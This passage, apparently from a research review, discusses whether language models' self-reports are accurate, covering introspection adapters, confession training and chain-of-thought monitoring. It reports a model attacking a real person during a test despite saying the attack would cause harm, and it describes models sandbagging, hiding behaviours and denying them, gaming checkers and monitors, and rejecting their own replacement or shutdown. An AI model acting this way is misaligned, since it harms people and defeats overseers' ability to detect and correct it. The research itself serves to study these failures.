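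*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett et al., 2025) asked models to report, in numbers, how much weight they gave each attribute when making a choice. It fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between pairs of products, such as two flats described by floor area, natural light, ceiling height and two other attributes. Randomly generated weights determined the right choice, so common sense about flats didn't help. The training examples showed only which flat to choose. There were 100 kinds of choice, each with five attributes, and for each kind the model chose on behalf of a particular character, such as Macbeth.

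The researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute, using new conversations where the models couldn't see their earlier choices. The reported weights correlated at about 0.5 with the weights the models had learned to use. After further training on examples of accurate reports, the correlation rose to about 0.75 for kinds of choice the examples didn't cover.

As with Betley's models, it is unclear why the reports are accurate. They might draw on the weights in the process that makes the model's choices. Or fine-tuning might have stored a statement such as "Macbeth cares most about floor area" separately from whatever determines the choices. The statement would be correct, but its only connection with the choices would be that the same fine-tuning produced both. If later training changed the choices but not the statement, the model would go on reporting its old preferences.

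### When accurate reports appear in training

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, investigated what happens inside the network. They trained Qwen3 models on 100 characters. Each character chose among one kind of object according to a score,

U = p₁z₁ + p₂z₂ + … + p₅z₅,

where zᵢ says where an attribute lies in its range, from 0 to 1, and pᵢ is the character's hidden weight for that attribute, from −100 to 100. Suppose Prometheus gives a hotel's guest rating a weight of 100 and its noise a weight of −50, and ignores everything else. Hotel A has a rating of 0.75 and noise of 0.5 on these scales, so its score is 75 − 25 = 50. Hotel B, with 0.5 and 0.1, scores 50 − 5 = 45. The model learns to answer "A" for Prometheus but never sees the weights.

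The researchers used the model's choices to calculate which weights it was using. They compared these with the hidden weights to see whether the model had learned the task, and with the weights it reported in separate conversations. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, learned to choose according to the hidden weights long before it learned to report the weights it was using.

| Training step | Choices and hidden weights | Reports and choices |
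|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The figures are correlations. Between these two points, the model's reports improved far more than its choices, although nobody had trained it to report anything. Smaller Qwen models learned to choose almost as well but never became good at reporting, and the reports of the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up negatively correlated with their choices, which the researchers can't explain.

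The delay seems to depend on where the network stores the preferences. Training changed only an *adapter*, a small set of extra parameters in each layer, so the researchers could remove it a few layers at a time. They found that the preferences were stored five or six layers earlier at step 3,000 than at step 1,000. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that the mechanisms that put information into words can use a preference only if it is available early enough. To test this, they repeated the training on a 14-billion-parameter model that had failed to report accurately, changing only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. Its reports became much more accurate.

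They then compared the circuits for deciding and reporting. Starting from the early or the late version of the large model, they trained small adapters for new characters, which gave them 32 matched pairs. Both members of a pair chose well, but only the one built on the late version reported accurately. For each adapter, they estimated how much every part contributed to deciding (a list of numbers, d) and to reporting (another list, r), and computed

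similarity = (d · r) / (|d| |r|),

which is 1 if the two tasks rely on the same parts in the same proportions and 0 if the lists are unrelated. The average was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. In both groups, the layer that contributed most to reporting was layer 38. For deciding, it was also layer 38 in the accurate models, but layer 49 in the others.

Because these scores are estimates, the researchers also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share. This is evidence against two separate traces, because a trace used only for reports should do little to restore the choices.

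The method can't yet certify an individual model, because the two groups' scores overlap. Some accurate reporters had low similarity, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest these may be correct confabulators, whose reports are right but come from a separate mechanism. The preferences were also much simpler than a value like honesty, since they consisted of five known attributes and a formula for combining them.

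The experiment also helps clarify what "I" refers to in a model's reports. One set of parameters encoded the preferences of 100 characters, so "I want a quiet hotel" could be true when the model answered as Prometheus and false when it answered as another character. The accurate reports were therefore about characters, and the parameters as a whole had no single preference that a report could describe.

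### When answers and conduct differ

A model's answer about a choice can also differ from what it does in the same situation. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at UK AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real person unconnected to the test. While working, the model had written that its target was a simulated part of the exercise. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

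Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation to find out whether this belief explained the attack. They took a summary of the model's work from just before the key step and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real outsider. They then either let the model continue from each version or asked it about the target and the limits of the test.

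With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the test's limits. But it attacked at the same rate as before, and even with all 16 additions it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording, because when the question was just whether the target was real, only three models showed a clear gap. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected an alignment test.

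Mythos 5's answers might have been its honest judgment, which it forgot while working. When it attacked, it often didn't consider harm, or gave poor reasons for thinking the target was simulated. When models were asked whether the target was real, every clearly invalid argument the researchers found was for the conclusion that it wasn't. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect it comes from a drive to complete tasks.

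On this explanation, the model may "value" not harming people in the sense that it reports this value and can recognise harm. But evidence of harm changed its answers and not its choices, while a direct instruction stopped most of the attacks. In this situation, its conduct depended much more on what it was told to do than on whether anyone would get hurt, which is the opposite of what someone who had only interviewed the model would have expected.

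The replays were simulated and covered one kind of task. But the model had the same parameters and the same preceding summary whether it was answering or acting, so differences in either can't explain the gap. An interview about values is one particular situation, and a model may behave differently in the middle of a long task.

### Reports that help make themselves true

So far, a report about values has counted as a description of something that already exists. The philosopher Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), argues that people often use such sentences differently. Suppose a man has missed his last five deadlines and a colleague asks whether he means to finish by Friday. He could examine his record and predict that he won't. Or he could consider the reasons for finishing, make up his mind and answer, "Yes, I do." Moran calls the second kind of answer an *avowal*. The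 man is committing himself rather than reporting a discovery about himself, and his answer is true if he then treats the matter as settled.

A language model's statements can also influence what it does next. After the model writes "I value honesty", an honest continuation fits the text better than a dishonest one, so making the statement can help make it true.

Training on self-descriptions can have a similar effect across conversations. The dialogues that Hao and Ho used stated only what "I" refers to and when that thing would cease to exist, without expressing any preferences. After training, a model taught to identify with its parameters was 45 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to replace and delete them. Models taught to identify with the running process became 52 points more likely to reject a proposal to end it. For models taught to identify with their goal, the corresponding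 rise was only 8 points. Marks and colleagues suggest that Claude's constitution works similarly, because it describes Claude's character and also helps create it. In both cases people wrote the descriptions, so the process is more like an upbringing than like a person making up her own mind.

An avowal can be faithful only about what the assistant does after making it. If the assistant tells the novelist "I value honesty" and then criticises his next chapter frankly because of that commitment, the avowal correctly identifies part of what produced the criticism. It doesn't make the earlier praise honest, and "I praised chapter three because I value honesty" remains false. An avowal also affects only the conversation that contains it, unless the system stores it or a developer trains on it. If it is read as a claim about the persona in general, it still needs evidence from other conversations.

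Researchers could test this by adding the statement to a randomly chosen half of a set of otherwise identical conversations, and then giving the model opportunities to lie. The following figures are invented.

| Honest without the statement | Honest with the statement | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | It describes an existing tendency |
| 60% | 90% | It helps make itself true |
| 60% | 60% | It has no effect on conduct |

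The researchers should write the statement into the model's turn themselves, because a model that volunteers it may already be more honest. In other conversations, they should attribute the same sentence to the user. If that has the same effect, the model is responding to the topic of honesty, and its own commitment adds nothing. Later in the conversation, the user should ask for a comforting lie. A commitment should survive the first request to break it, so if the effect disappears then, the statement was not much of a commitment.

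The AISI replays could provide a harder test. The researchers questioned Mythos 5 separately from the runs in which it continued the task, so its answers could not affect what it did. They could instead ask about the target first, leave the model's answer in the conversation and then let it continue. If it attacked less often after writing that the attack would harm a real person, then its own statement would have restrained it, even though 16 pieces of evidence had not.

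## What training can do to make self-reports accurate

Developers can also try to train a model to describe itself accurately, but the correct answers needed for this training are hard to get. Anyone can check whether 391 is prime, whereas nobody has verified facts about a network to use as the correct answer to "Why did you choose C?" If developers train on explanations that people find convincing, the model learns to give convincing explanations, which may not be accurate.

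Researchers have found several ways around this problem. They can implant a behaviour in the model, so they know what a true report would be. They can also measure how the model's answers change when they alter the question, or have a second model judge the report. Another method is to reward written reasoning for being statistically connected to the answer.

### Implanting a behaviour first

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned thousands of copies of a model to give each one a hidden habit. One copy brought up NBA basketball whenever a message began "Your SEP code is 432", and otherwise answered normally. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra parameters, meant to make any copy it was attached to answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" They had chosen the topics themselves, so they knew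 the right answer for every copy.

Researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on 100 others with new topics. A judge model rated how close each answer was to the true topic on a scale from 1 to 5. Qwen3-4B averaged 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. Another model, which guessed the topic from a copy's replies to 20 ordinary questions, averaged 1.38. Without the trigger, those replies revealed almost nothing about the topic, so the adapter must have drawn on information inside the network.

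The skill was narrow, however. Goel and colleagues trained a second adapter on copies that had learned news stories. It scored 4.22 at summarising the stories as headlines but only 1.22 on hidden topics, and the topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines. When the researchers trained adapters to name the trigger code, they got no correct answers in 100 attempts with any of five models. They tentatively suggest that a network can name a topic by partly activating the habit, but that naming the trigger would require working backwards from a detector to the input that sets it off.

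### Introspection adapters

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to larger models and a much wider range of behaviours. The researchers built nearly 700 fine-tuned models in eight categories. Some models downplayed fire risks, some added mistakes when a user asked them to fix spelling, and some always chose the cheapest home. The researchers trained an adapter on correct descriptions of these behaviours, usually from six or seven of the categories. They then had it describe models it hadn't seen, scored its answers against the known behaviours, and trained it to give accurate descriptions rather than invented ones.

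The main test used AuditBench, a set of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly promoting Russia's interests, and to deny having it. An AI investigator questions each model with the help of one tool and succeeds if any of its ten guesses about the behaviour is right. It succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. The best tool that used the network's internals, which Shenoy and colleagues identify as a model trained to answer questions about activations, reached 44%. These figures are success rates for whole investigations, not the share of the adapter's statements that were true.

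Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on models unlike any in its training.

- Nine models helped with harmful requests if the user wrote them in a cipher. A program condensed the adapter's answers into five suspected behaviours, and the list included the willingness to help in 57.8% of runs. The adapter never mentioned the cipher.
- One model had 52 habits that all served a hidden goal, which was to please the model that scored its answers. It admitted to two of them without the adapter and 16 with it, but it never stated the goal.
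- Two models *sandbagged*, meaning that they deliberately did badly on some tests. Ten earlier methods had failed to detect this reliably. With the adapter, 33.0% of their answers claimed some kind of sandbagging, though usually with details taken from the adapter's training examples.

The adapter also made 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models claim sandbagging, although those models don't sandbag. Suppose one model in ten sandbags and these rates hold. A single claim of sandbagging would then be true with probability

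0.1 × 0.330 / (0.1 × 0.330 + 0.9 × 0.158) ≈ 0.19.

Asking again helps only if the adapter's mistakes vary from one question to the next. If an irrelevant feature of a model causes the adapter to report sandbagging, the adapter will keep reporting it when asked again.

Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the adapter often invents reports, especially when they attach it to the original model that all the copies came from. It then tends to describe behaviours from its training set. This is a problem for developers, who usually want to know about the original model. To test whether an adapter could detect a behaviour that the original model already had, the researchers started with a model that had a hidden behaviour and trained an adapter on copies of it with further behaviours. The adapter reported the hidden behaviour in 8% to 10% of answers. When they implanted the same behaviours after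 training the adapter, the rates were 22% and 26%. Without an adapter, the rates were zero.

Larger models benefited more from an adapter. Among Qwen3 models with one, the share of correct reports about new examples of familiar categories rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. Without an adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size.

### Explanations that follow a changing model

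Implanted behaviours give researchers correct labels only for behaviours they thought of implanting, but an experiment can supply labels for behaviours the model already has. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a line such as "Hint: A", and then the same questions without the hint. If the model answers A with the hint and B without it, the right reply to "If the hint were removed, how would your answer change?" is "It would change to B." Researchers can produce this label without understanding the network. They did the same for moral judgments of people's stories and for refusals of requests. Before training, the model's replies were right only 14% to 18% of the time.

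Training on such labels has a drawback, because it changes the model and the labels still describe the old one. Guo and colleagues therefore added a penalty for changing the model's answers. Training minimised

error in the explanations + λ × change in the answers,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Some answers changed anyway. With the hint questions, the trained model's behaviour still matched the original's on about 80% of test items.

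The remaining items distinguish imitation from self-description. A model that had only learned to imitate its labels should describe the old behaviour. Instead, the trained model's explanations matched its current behaviour 88% of the time and the original model's 78.5% of the time, even though none of its labels were based on its new behaviour. Where the two behaviours conflicted, the explanations matched the current one in 79% of cases for hints, 82% for moral judgments and 63% for refusals. Guo and colleagues call this *introspective coupling*.

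The new behaviour might simply have been easier to predict. To check this, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on the changed model's answers and explanations. This copy explained the changed model correctly only 78.5% of the time, so the changed model explained itself more accurately than the copy did.

Guo and colleagues also copied activations from one question into another and measured the effects on the answer and on the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the explanation draws on the same computation as the answer. To report what it would say without the hint, the model may work out that answer, as Binder and colleagues proposed for self-prediction. The report would then follow the model's behaviour automatically. They don't claim that the model is aware of its own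 processing, and a correct reply doesn't show how the hint influenced the answer.

Coupling doesn't always occur. Without the penalty, the model's answers moved much further from the original, and its explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new. In another experiment, the researchers kept updating the labels but randomly made some of them wrong. Coupling appeared when at least 70% of the labels agreed with the model's current behaviour, but not at 60%.

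Yet the labels can come from a different model. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen entirely on explanations of Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour, which agreed with Qwen's own on only 53% of questions. Qwen still explained itself better than it explained Llama, though its accuracy fell to 69%. This result is hard to reconcile with a general threshold of 70%. Perhaps Llama's labels did less harm than random labels because they described how some model responds to hints. Guo and colleagues also found evidence against their account when they varied the learning rate, and they say the account is incomplete.

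The most useful result for developers is that a model can learn a new behaviour and learn to explain it at the same time. The researchers trained a model on answers to made-up nonsense questions, alongside explanations of its answers to ordinary questions. It correctly explained its behaviour on the nonsense questions 90.5% of the time, although it had seen no explanations of them. A model without the nonsense training did no better than chance at explaining that behaviour. So developers may not need new labelled explanations each time they change a model. But every model in the study answered one kind of question in one fixed format, and the method needs varied behaviour to learn from. For example, a model that refuses nearly every harmful request, whoever asks, can learn to reply "My answer wouldn't change" without examining anything.

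### Rewarding confessions

For many tasks, neither an implanted behaviour nor a simple experiment provides a label. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training with a judge model instead. After the main answer, a system message asks the model for a *confession*, which lists the instructions it should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and mentions any doubts. The judge rewards the confession only for honesty and thoroughness. The confession doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that admits to cheating keeps the reward it got by cheating.

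OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it in situations designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess was 4.4%. As worded, this is a share of all responses, so the share of violations that went unconfessed would be higher. If a model broke its instructions in 20% of responses, for example, 4.4% would mean that it hid or missed 22% of its violations.

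Although a model could learn to deceive a judge that makes mistakes, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn the reward. Honesty earns more reward on average if the judge is more likely to accept an honest admission than a false denial. For example, a programmer may find it hard to solve a problem but easy to point to the line of code that cheats, and the judge can easily check that line.

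In one experiment, a model had to write sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words, then confess any failure to do so. A weak judge that was bad at counting scored both the answer and the confession. The model learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. But its confessions became more accurate during training, and by the end it admitted nearly every failure.

A reply on a discussion forum, *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, objects that checking a model's claim that everything is fine is as hard as checking its main answer. A judge that can't find the fault will accept most denials, so q may be as high as h, in which case the model gains nothing by being honest. The argument that confessions will be honest is therefore weakest for the faults that are hardest to detect, which are the ones developers would most like a model to confess.

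It is also unclear how much of the improvement was in honesty. The largest change Barak and colleagues found between confessions before and after training was that the model admitted bad behaviour it had previously said it was unsure about. Training could have caused this by making the model more thorough rather than more honest. On tests of sandbagging, the trained model seemed to do worse. It often admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but not that it had done so to avoid a rule against deploying models that scored above 50%. Similarly, the model that admitted 16 habits never admitted its goal.

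A confession doesn't have to involve introspection either. In the word-counting example, the model could find its mistake by counting the words again, as any reader could. Barak and colleagues point out that attention gives the model access to its activations from the original answer, which an outside judge lacks. But they haven't yet tested whether the model reports on its own answers more accurately than on another model's. If it doesn't, a separate reviewer could report on them just as well.

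### Rewarding informative reasoning

Confessions come after the answer. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, tried to improve the reasoning that comes before it, without any labels. Their method rewards a chain of thought for making the model's answer more predictable. For each prompt x, the model writes 16 chains of thought, each followed by an answer. A chain of thought z with answer o then scores

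log P(o | z, x) − log (average of P(o | z′, x) over all 16 chains z′).

Suppose a chain of thought gives its answer a probability of 0.8, and each of the other 15 gives that answer 0.05. The average across all 16 is about 0.097, so the score is log(0.8 / 0.097), or about 2.1. If all 16 give the answer a probability of 0.8, the score is zero, because the particular text made no difference.

The researchers tested this on tasks with a loophole. In one, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters solved hard mathematics problems, but the program that checked its answers also accepted any negative number. When the researchers rewarded only accepted answers, the model learned to write genuine-looking working and then give a negative number. When they added a reward for reasoning that a monitoring model rated as innocent, the model became better at fooling the monitor. Adding the reward for informative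 reasoning prevented this. If the working leads to 12, it doesn't help to predict "−1", so the model could earn the reward only by revealing the trick or by giving the answer its working led to. In the mathematics task, it never used the loophole.

On a coding task, the model gradually stopped cheating. On a third task, translating theorems into the formal language Lean, it cheated less but didn't stop. A judge model also rated, from 0 to 4, how fully the reasoning accounted for the answer.

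| Rewards used in training | Coding | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Accepted answers and innocent-looking reasoning | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Both of these and informative reasoning | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

In the mathematics column, the model that had learned to mislead the monitor scored almost as high as the one that didn't cheat, so this rating doesn't measure faithfulness.

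A model could game the reward by copying its answer into its reasoning. To encourage this, Anwar and colleagues told the much larger GPT-OSS-120B that the grader favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of its chains of thought containing at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8% to 55.1%, but a judge found deliberate gaming in only 0.9% of them, and the model's average score rose only modestly. Copying does not raise the reward when all 16 attempts reach the same answer, because the other chains of thought predict it too. When the attempts disagree, stating the answer early makes it more predictable, whether or not the stated reasons are true.

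Anwar and colleagues also prove that an informative chain of thought doesn't necessarily help a monitor, because what it reveals about the answer may be unrelated to what the monitor is meant to detect. The text could also carry its information in a private code that the monitor can't read. This reward is better suited to revealing what a model is about to do than what influenced it, because the score already takes the prompt into account. If a professor's remark in the prompt leads a model to argue for C, the argument makes C predictable, and acknowledging the professor's influence may add nothing to the score.

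### Tools that put activations into words

Some methods produce a description of a model's activation without requiring the model to say anything about itself. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the *natural language autoencoder*, which consists of two language models. One turns an activation into text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Training rewards both models when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so nobody has to know what the activation means.

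But the two models could learn a shared code that misleads human readers. If one wrote "Tuesday" for every activation about oceans and the other read "Tuesday" as oceans, the reconstruction would be perfect but the description would be false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that something like this can happen. Before the main training, these systems learn from another model's guesses about what an activation might mean. When researchers replaced those guesses with implausible statements, the trained system rebuilt activations almost as accurately as before, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Sutter and colleagues' result about unrestricted mappings similarly shows that a mapping can preserve all the information in a network without giving it the right interpretation.

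In *Self-Interpretable Concept Representations*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues leave the model unchanged and have it describe its own activation patterns. They train only a scale factor and a fixed list of numbers, which adjust a pattern before the model reads it. With this adjustment, the model's top answer named the right topic 94% of the time, compared with 1% without training. The method also found intermediate steps that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. "Texas" might be such a step when a model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The training examples pair patterns with labels from outside the model, so the method still depends on reasonably good labels.

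Tools that describe a model's activations give researchers evidence about its state to compare with its self-reports. If a model says it isn't thinking about oceans but a well-tested tool finds "oceans" in its activations, researchers have reason to doubt the self-report. The tool and the self-report can also fail separately, because training a model to deny something needn't change how the tool reads its activations.

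### Is an adapter's report the model's own?

An introspection adapter falls between these cases. The model answers in the first person, "I downplay fire risks", but only when researchers have added the adapter, and it may deny the same behaviour without it.

A very small addition can make a model's reports more accurate, which is one reason to treat them as the model's own. Shenoy and colleagues added a fixed list of numbers at one layer of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and correct reports became 2.38 times as frequent. The list was the same for every fine-tuned copy, so the details that distinguished one copy's report from another's must have come from the copies themselves. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapter draws out knowledge the model already has, but leave open whether this is introspection in the strict sense.

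However, training also biases the adapter's reports. It describes sandbagging in terms of the passwords in its training data, and it reports behaviours from that data in models that lack them. When the researchers included helpful medical experts and similar harmless characters in the training examples, the adapter's rate of correct reports about one group of misaligned models fell from 40.5% to 25.6%.

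The adapter also changes the model it is attached to, so the model with the adapter produces a report about the model without it. This resembles Tarski's separation of an object language from a metalanguage. The adapter doesn't supply a new language, since both systems write English, but it supplies something like an interpretation by linking states of the network to the words researchers chose for them. Unlike the clauses of a truth definition, these links can't be read, because they are encoded in parameters.

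Tarski's theorem doesn't require the interpretation to come from outside. In Guo and colleagues' models, the same parameters produce the answer and the explanation, with no detachable part, and the explanation changes when the answer does. These models are a clearer case of a model describing itself than an introspection adapter is, although people chose the question and the format. With an adapter, the facts seem to come from the model and much of the interpretation from the researchers.

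If the adapter is an outside describer, developers need to measure how often it misses a behaviour and how often it raises a false alarm, using models whose behaviour they already know. They also need to repeat these checks when they apply it to a new kind of model. The model's own honesty matters less in this case, but good results on these checks don't make its ordinary answers more trustworthy, because users talk to the model without the adapter.

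If the report is the model's own, the usual reasons for doubting a speaker apply. Training may have taught the persona to deny certain things or to admit whatever a judge expects to hear. Asking the model whether its new reports are accurate won't help, since the same training may have shaped that answer too.

Suppose the model says "I downplay fire risks" with the adapter and "I always take fire risks seriously" without it. If it were an AuditBench model, we would know which statement to believe, because AuditBench implanted the behaviour and trained the denial. A developer with an ordinary model doesn't know, and an adapter trained on models that downplay fire risks might produce that confession even if this model doesn't downplay them. The developer can find out by asking the model, without the adapter, a few hundred questions about faulty wiring and blocked exits. The adapter helps by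 suggesting fire safety as something to test, which the developer might not otherwise have thought of.
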